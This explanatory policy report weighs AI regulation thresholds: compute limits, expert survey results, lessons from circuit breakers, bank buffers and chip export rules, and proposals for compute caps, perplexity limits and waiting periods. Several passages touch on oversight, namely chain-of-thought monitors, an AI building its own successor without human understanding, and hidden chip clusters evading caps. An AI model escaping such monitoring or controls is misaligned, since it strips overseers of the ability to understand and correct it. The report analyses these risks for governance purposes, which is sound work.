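A compute threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would also catch a lot of harmless work. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, tried to measure the overlap by estimating the compute four harmful campaigns would need with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. The campaigns were an email fraud like the one that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, a network of automated accounts posting about Brexit, fraud with cloned voices, and extortion with fake nude images.

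Puri divided each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or generating an image, and measured how much computing such tasks took on an NVIDIA V100 chip. Puri then ran simulations that varied the size of the campaign and the model, and extended the ranges tenfold in each direction to allow for hidden tasks and more efficient methods. Ten V100s, available on eBay for thousands of dollars, would be enough for any of the campaigns.

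The table gives Puri's estimates for five ordinary workloads, converted to single operations.

| Workload | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing one day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening one day of email for fraud at an organisation of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
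| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that each of these workloads needs more computing than any of the campaigns, but the published inputs do not support this in every case. The Brexit campaign involves 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the campaign needs between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is at least ten times as much as one day of email screening, but the campaign lasts 15 to 30 days. Over 20 working days, email screening could need as much computing as the smallest version of the campaign.

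A limit of 10¹⁶ operations would stop the Brexit campaign, but it would also stop the driving, protein and advertising work. A trigger is useful only if danger is more likely above it than below it, and at this scale we can tell very little about who is dangerous from how much computing they use.

These totals measure the use of a model, while the thresholds in current law apply to training compute. Lawmakers would have to lower those thresholds a long way to cover small models. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, around 1/240 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

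Governments could instead restrict the chips, but the campaigns can run on chips that American export controls do not cover. Puri argues that controls strict enough to stop the campaigns would hurt chip makers, strain international relations and hinder research collaboration. The study measures the overlap in operations and does not estimate the cost of this disruption. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns. But small models are improving quickly. The model size needed to score 35 per cent on a set of common benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year.

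Instead of relying on compute limits, Puri suggests testing capabilities, using AI for defence, adding filters and watermarks, and preparing institutions and the public for attacks.

### What experts agree on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD expert network. In September and October 2024, 166 took part, and 116 completed the survey. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the participants who gave their sector. The table shows average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

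| Statement, condensed | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 1.23 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
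| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute thresholds | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts disagreed more about whether to define some thresholds by compute than about any other statement. Private-sector participants were less favourable towards compute, averaging −0.17 on using it to identify models for scrutiny, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. The private-sector averages may come from very few people, because all five that were published are exact twelfths, as they would be with only 12 respondents.

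A public consultation, open from July to October 2024, drew 45 participants. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold, 3 thought compute was enough by itself, and 4 strongly opposed using it. One participant worried that a low threshold would subject too many models to scrutiny and that a high one would have no practical effect.

The experts' answers about the number of tiers are harder to interpret. They supported a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which no further safeguards are needed (0.91). Between the two, they wanted companies to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). Together, these answers amount to support for a tolerance band, yet the average was only 0.02 when the experts were asked directly whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds. Some may have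 wanted more than two tiers, an option that averaged 0.50, and others may have found the wording confusing.

The survey asked whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, and the average response was exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable current risk estimates. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and some participants doubted that they are. Opinions may also have changed since the survey, which took place before developers began reporting in 2025 that their models might have reached thresholds.

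## Evidence from stock exchanges, banks, labour law and chip exports

AI thresholds are too new to have produced much data on their effects. Stock exchanges, banks, French employers and chip makers have dealt with thresholds for longer, and their records show how people behave as they approach one.

### Trading halts and the magnet effect

A circuit breaker halts trading across a stock market when an index falls by a set amount in a day, so that investors have time to gather information before they sell. China introduced a two-step circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 major Chinese stocks, moved 5 per cent from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7 per cent, the market closed for the day.

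Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5 per cent at 1:12 p.m. and reached 7 per cent less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit 5 per cent at 9:42 a.m. and 7 per cent at 9:58, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January.

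In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but blamed it for a "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported that analysts thought the two levels were too low and too close together. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2016), reported that the same rule would have suspended trading 20 times in summer 2015. It also noted that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors another reason to sell that week.

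*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how a magnet effect could arise even among investors who do not panic. In a simpler version circulated in 2017, an optimist and a pessimist trade a single stock. Without a breaker, the price reflects both their views, weighted by their wealth. If the market closes, the optimist can't sell when bad news arrives, so holding shares bought with borrowed money becomes too risky. The pessimist then sets the price, however little of the total wealth he has. The optimist foresees this and starts selling shares before the closure, which lowers the price, makes it more volatile and raises the chance of a halt.

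Anyone who chooses a trigger using price records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will fire, so BOFIT's count of 20 suspensions may well have been too low.

The researchers then looked at trades in S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the main US share index) from 2013 to 2020. Volatility rose as the market neared the trigger, and rose faster the closer it got, according to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. That fits the model, but markets are volatile during big falls with or without a breaker, and the US had one throughout those years, so the data include no period without one for comparison.

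Jian and colleagues compared trading with and without a circuit breaker, though they had only four trading days with one. Near the trigger, they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the probability that the price would fall. Sudden price jumps did become more likely, but not during similarly large index moves in the period without a breaker. The Chinese data seem to show a magnet effect, but a narrower one than the model predicts.

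### The American steps

US regulators have had much longer to adjust their circuit breaker. The table shows the lowest trigger at each stage, based on the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) and the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges wrote the working group's report with advisers from trading firms.

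| Year set | Lowest trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow Jones index, then a 12% fall | By July 1996, 250 points was a fall of only 4.5% |
| 1997 | 350 points | Fired in October 1997 at 4.5%; the next trigger closed the market the same day |
| 1998 | 10% | Did not fire in May 2010, when the market fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes |
| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500, with further steps at 13% and 20% | Fired four times in March 2020 |

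A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The index fell by more than 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. It kept falling after each halt, and was down 12.2 per cent at its lowest on the worst day, but it never reached the 13 per cent threshold.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that the 7 and 13 per cent triggers had no magnet effect, since the index settled at levels unrelated to either. This is decent evidence about the 13 per cent trigger but little evidence about the 7 per cent trigger. On three of the four days the halt came within six minutes of the opening, once after a single second, so there was hardly any time for a rush to show up in trading. The SEC, the US securities regulator, accepted that the halts had done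 no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared affected and unaffected trading and found both effects. Volatility rose just after the market reopened, but investors also bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. In Chen and colleagues' model, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading is risk-sharing and how much is irrational speculation.

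China left two percentage points between the market fall that paused trading and the one that closed the market, and prices crossed that gap in minutes. The US left six points between its first two steps, and both of those only pause trading. An AI rule with a warning level just below a ban could have the same problem as China's, because developers would mainly take the warning as a reason to hurry.

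A rush is most likely if the trigger depends on the whole industry. No single investor controls a share index, so one who holds back from selling does not prevent a trading halt. Similarly, if a rule stopped all large training runs once any company's model reached a certain capability, each company would have a reason to start its own run early. Current compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so a developer can avoid the duties by staying below the threshold.

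The American triggers also became outdated, much as compute thresholds do. Rising share prices reduced the fall needed to set off one trigger from 12 per cent to 4.5 per cent in under eight years, and regulators solved this by defining the triggers as percentages. That works for shares because a 10 per cent fall means roughly the same thing at any price level. A relative compute threshold lacks this advantage because a dangerous capability doesn't become safer when the largest training runs grow.

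AI regulators could more easily copy the American review rule. It requires exchanges to report on any trading halt within six months and to review the system after a 5 per cent fall, even if trading never stopped, so near misses are reviewed too.

### Bank buffers that banks avoid

Banks have a tolerance band that regulators explicitly want them to use. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, must be at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), add a "conservation buffer" of 2.5 per cent on top of this minimum. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer can keep operating, but it must retain more of its earnings the further its capital falls.

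| Capital ratio | Share of earnings the bank must keep | Most it can pay out if it earns €1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7% | None | €1 billion |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% | €600 million |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% | €400 million |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% | €200 million |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% | Nothing |

The payout limits cover dividends, share buybacks and staff bonuses. The Basel Committee, which writes the rules, says the buffer is not a second minimum and expects banks to draw on it when necessary. It describes the constraints at the top of the range as minimal. That is true for a bank that normally pays out half its earnings, since the first step would not affect it. But a bank that wants to pay out all its earnings would have to cut its payout by €400 million at the first step and by another €200 million at each later one.

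When the pandemic hit in 2020, supervisors encouraged banks to use their capital buffers to keep lending. Banks were reluctant, according to an International Monetary Fund working paper by Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022). If investors expect a bank to rebuild its buffer later, they treat the missing capital as a shortfall, and the share price falls. The bank then gains from using its buffer only if the extra lending earns more than the bank loses from the lower share price. Abad and Garcia Pascual estimate that this is rare.

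The direct evidence is weaker. The Basel Committee acknowledged in an early review, quoted in IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress*, that the framework "has not yet been clearly tested", though there were signs that banks would have hesitated to use their buffers if they had needed to. The Committee's later evaluation (Basel Committee, 2022) found some indications that banks with more capital to spare lent more. Banks close to the buffer may have lent less for other reasons, such as weaker borrowers. But the evaluation also found that temporary cuts in capital requirements supported lending, which makes it more plausible that the requirements were holding banks back.

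Other rules also make some of the buffer unusable. *How usable are capital buffers*, by Leitner, Dvorak and colleagues, studies euro-area banks from 2016 to 2022. These banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, a capital requirement that ignores how risky the assets are. If a bank could lose €10 billion before breaching its risk-weighted minimum but only €2 billion before breaching the leverage ratio, four-fifths of its buffer would be unusable.

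A developer in an AI tolerance band could face the same stigma if customers or investors took a warning as a sign of trouble. Developers might then test less thoroughly to keep their scores below the warning level. They have less reason to avoid the first step when it is light and routine. Regulators should also check that a band in one rule does not overlap with a heavier duty in another.

The comparison has limits, because a healthy bank can stay out of its buffer for decades, while a developer that keeps improving its models will eventually pass through any fixed band. A high capability rating may even help the developer sell the model. Stigma is therefore more likely to delay a developer's entry into the band than to prevent it.

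### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws, such as the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. France has unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above, whereas the number of firms would decline fairly smoothly with size if size had no legal consequences. This bunching, as economists call it, suggests that some firms stay small to avoid the duties.

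*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs. Its model assumes that better managers run larger firms. The law discourages some good managers from expanding and makes labour more expensive for those who do, so too many people work for less productive firms.

They estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, or €92,000 a year for a firm with a €4 million payroll. The total loss to the economy is 3.4 per cent of GDP, but it would be 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. More than half of the loss therefore comes from the rules interacting with rigid wages, and nobody could estimate that part by counting the firms with 49 employees.

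In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues gave a wider range, from below 1 per cent of GDP to above 5, and found that workers lost the most and small firms gained. Likewise in AI policy, the companies that complain about a threshold are not necessarily the ones that bear its cost, and small developers could benefit from a rule that burdens only their larger rivals.

Headcount thresholds closely resemble compute thresholds in one respect, since firms choose how many people to employ and developers choose how much compute to use. Both can avoid duties by staying just below a threshold, and the temptation to do so is strongest when crossing it triggers all the duties at once. Spreading the duties over several thresholds should weaken that temptation, but it would also create more thresholds to stay below.

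A firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid labour rules that start at 50 is smaller as a result, and society mainly loses production. A developer that stops training just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, however, can make up the difference with better data or more inference compute, so society may lose little output but more safety.

The size of the French estimate does not apply to AI, because it covers a whole economy over many years, while only a few dozen AI models were above the EU's threshold in 2025.

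### Chips designed to fit export limits

American limits on chip exports to China show how quickly a company can design around a threshold. Under the US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022, a chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. A chip needed an export licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

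Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but a connection cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure, and it chose the one that mattered less to many customers.

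The department redrew the limits in October 2023. It dropped the connection speed criterion, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip, and added a lower tier based on the score and the chip's performance per square millimetre. For a chip as dense as the H20, Nvidia's next product for China, that tier began at 2,400. The H20 scored 2,368, 1.3 per cent below. It also had very fast memory, which is valuable for running large models and which the limits did not cover.

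In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia warned that this could lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

The US took a year to change its chip limits the first time and 18 months the second. Each time, a chipmaker had designed a chip to fit the old limits, and the H20 charge shows what a sudden change can cost a company that complied with the letter of the rule. A regulator can shorten this cycle of redesign and revision by requiring a licence when a product exceeds any one of several limits. California's upper tier has the same weakness as the 2022 chip rule, because a developer can avoid it by staying under either the compute limit or the revenue limit.

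A chip's specifications are public, so anyone could see how close the H20 was to the limit. Developers often keep their training compute secret, which makes it much harder to detect whether they are deliberately staying just under a threshold. But they have less reason than Nvidia to do so, because exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP brings tests and paperwork, while Nvidia could lose a whole market by exceeding a chip limit.

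### Looking for bunching in training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could avoid the thresholds by using techniques that raise a model's capabilities without much additional training compute. Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, so there is no evidence on whether any developers have done this.

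Until recently there were too few models for a good test. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and only 2 exceeded 10²⁶ as of April 2025. Suppose 20 models fell between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About three of them would be between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, just under the EU's threshold. Chance alone would put six or more there about 9 per cent of the time, so finding six would be only weak evidence that developers were deliberately staying below it.

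Poor data make the problem worse. Outsiders must estimate the training compute of many models. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. A real cluster below the threshold would then appear spread across both sides of it.

Future tests should have more models to work with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. With ten times as many models near the threshold, a doubling of the count just below it would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The EU's AI Office could run a better test than outsiders if it collected exact compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold, but developers do not have to notify it of models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

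## Compute caps, successive limits and waiting periods

No compute threshold now in force stops a company from training a larger model, but several proposals would prevent or slow such training. Some draft international agreements would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers halt at an agreed level of raw model quality until monitoring improves. Anthropic's chief executive proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

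### Compute caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set levels for training compute. The table gives these levels as reported in that paper, with the cost of that much compute at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above | Ban above | Computing cost at these levels |
|---|---|---|---|
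| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 10²⁴ FLOP | $7,000 and $700,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | 10²⁷ FLOP | $7 million and $700 million |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensing) | 10²⁷ FLOP | $7 million and $700 million |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | No lower level | 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million |

Where there are two levels, the ban starts at a hundred times the lower one. A company whose training compute grew fivefold a year would go from the lower level to the ban in about 2.9 years. Growth may well be slower, because larger projects take longer to prepare and investors are unsure of the returns, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues. At threefold a year, it would take 4.2 years. Developers decide how much compute to use before they start training, so none would reach the ban by surprise.

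The two pairs of levels would have very different effects today. The largest training runs have already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times Scher and colleagues' cap, so their ban would rule out new models on the scale of those already on sale. A cap of 10²⁷ would let the leading companies keep scaling up for about 17 months if training compute grows fivefold a year.

Scher and colleagues' monitored band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, would also cover much more ordinary work. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the lower limit after 240 billion tokens of training data, and one with 70 billion parameters reaches the upper limit after 2.4 trillion. A university group or start-up that trains its own mid-sized language model would typically fall within the band. The advertising system in Puri's list of ordinary workloads would not, because training it takes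 at most a thousandth of 10²² FLOP. A band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP would contain the main commercial models and leave academic work almost entirely free of duties.

A low cap leaves more room for training methods to improve before a dangerous model can be trained under it, but it is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the last of these to fail first.

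Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with computing power equivalent to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which can be used to calculate how long a hidden cluster running at full speed would take to break each cap.

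| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 116 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 116 days | 317 years |

Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed, but the difference between the columns is so large that this hardly affects the comparison. Inspectors can ignore small clusters when enforcing a cap of 10²⁷, but a cap of 10²⁴ requires them to find clusters that don't look distinctive from outside. This is probably why Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about two years at full speed to reach their cap.

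A determined cheat could exceed even the higher cap. Outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a cluster near the upper end would be hard to hide.

Two of the proposals also limit a cluster's processing speed. Miotti and colleagues would cap it at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre at 10²⁰. A cluster running at the maximum speed would take 3.2 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under Miotti and colleagues' limit and 116 days under Aguirre's. Other countries would have that long to respond if one left the agreement and started a forbidden run of that size on its largest permitted cluster.

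### Limits on perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Developers first pretrain a language model to guess the next token in a huge body of data, and only later teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. Perplexity measures how good the guesses are on material kept out of the training data. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI uses its logarithm, which is

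log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perfect score is zero. The last column of the table converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
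|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models from which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The scores are for OpenAI's internal code. Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that does original mathematics, and Pachocki emphasises that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70 either, and thinks developers may not be testing for it. He also expects that AI could cause a sudden run of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

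He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a stated milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down for signs of misbehaviour. This is an if-then commitment with an unusual tripwire, but the essay gives no figure for the limit and no test of whether a new monitor is good enough.

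A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute limit. Perplexity falls when a company trains more efficiently, so the limit accounts for better methods without anyone having to estimate the rate of progress. A developer can also measure perplexity throughout training and stop when it reaches the limit.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

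The limits are hard to space because the floor is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it were 0.30. Equal steps in the score could correspond to increasingly large jumps in ability as the score nears the floor, so later limits would have to be closer together.

A more serious problem is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Nearly all the progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, while letting OpenAI build everything else up to GPT-5.2. A limit on pretraining would also give companies more reason to look for improvements elsewhere.

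Comparison between companies looks easier to fix. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. For companies that don't, Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte, which averages the error over the bytes in the text. Suppose one model scores 0.80 per token with tokens averaging four bytes, and another scores 0.65 with tokens averaging three. The second looks better per token, but its error is 0.31 bits per byte, compared with 0.29 for the first.

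OpenAI's own series may not be fully consistent. Some of the apparent progress could come from a change in how OpenAI divides text, and the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small. If a rule attached financial consequences to differences in the second decimal place, it would need a larger dataset, held by someone other than the companies.

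On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the idea company policy, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Their essay for OpenAI proposes that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, with the first threshold depending on whether people can monitor the model. It would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly answers the criticism about reasoning.

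Altman and Brockman also want limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if researchers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Perplexity alone can't define such a limit, because it compares models with one another, not with people. Altman and Brockman also accept that applying the standards will require some judgement, but they don't say whose.

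### Waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposals on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants it to go more slowly. He is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of AI models. This ranges from help with routine programming, which companies have used for years, to a model building its own successor while no human intervenes or understands what it is doing. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

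The waiting period is meant to set a limit between these extremes. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests that a significantly more capable frontier model should not be used to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

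Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and delayed the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by then. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and UA.News says this will offset some of the delay.

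A 60-day wait delays the next model by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous one. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, then

delay to the next model = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. With a 14-day wait, they lose about 5 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, they lose 40 days during a 60-day wait. The rule therefore delays research more after a large jump than after a small one, and the delays add up over successive models.

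More detailed estimates of the delay are also in months rather than years. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland, who works there, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

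These estimates come from the same family of forecasts, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing many modest upgrades unless the law counted them together. A 60-day wait would also add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei, in his September essay, had hoped pacing might provide.

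A cap on the share of compute that a company may use for research on new capabilities could do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the rapid acceleration they expect. In their example, a company that now uses 64 per cent of its compute for such research would shift most of that share to customers and safety research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate such caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period remains effective later.

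IFP, a think tank, would have regulators set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Companies would move resources to safety or to applications only after crossing one. This would spare ordinary research, but nobody has set the thresholds yet.

### How the designs compare

| | Compute cap | Perplexity limit | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments that sign the agreement | Companies, under OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic for its own 14 days; Congress and an agency for a legal period |
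| What outsiders can check | Chips and large data centres | The score, if they can run the model on agreed data | How the company uses its models, if they have access to its records |
| How work goes further | The parties agree to raise the cap | Developers meet the monitoring milestone | The period runs out |
| A sudden jump in ability | No effect if compute stays the same | Caught if it comes from pretraining | Slower use of the model in research |

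Suppose a company finds a training method that is five times as efficient and uses it in a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model is as capable as one that would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method, but the run is still legal under a 10²⁷ cap and inspectors see nothing unusual. Under a perplexity limit, the company would see its score falling faster than expected and would have to stop when the score reached the limit.

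If the jump came from better training in reasoning instead, perplexity would hardly change. A waiting period covers both cases because it depends on the finished model, not the source of the improvement. But it does nothing to stop customers from misusing the model or thieves from stealing it. Amodei would address those risks with separate tests and a government power to block models.

The designs also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A waiting period expires automatically, so work can go ahead if an agency is too slow or short of staff to act in time. A perplexity limit stays in place until developers meet the milestone, and a compute cap stays until governments agree to change it. If research on monitoring stalled, companies with billions of dollars at stake would press to have the milestone declared met, so the milestone's definition matters at least as much as the perplexity score.

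Checking a waiting period is difficult because a company could run the new model on research using computers that the auditors don't know about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that even a delay to internal use requires audited accounts of what a company does with its compute. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that the company itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. Evaluators working inside the company could help, but thezvi complains that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised.

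If companies agree among themselves on limits that slow them down, this could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law may forbid. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A perplexity limit is especially open to an antitrust challenge because OpenAI wants its rivals to adopt the same one.

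Legislation would solve this, but President Trump opposes binding AI rules. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a waiting period, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

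### Rivals abroad and the power of regulators

A national waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. If China were six and a half months behind the United States and kept up its pace, a four-month American delay would erase well over half the American lead.

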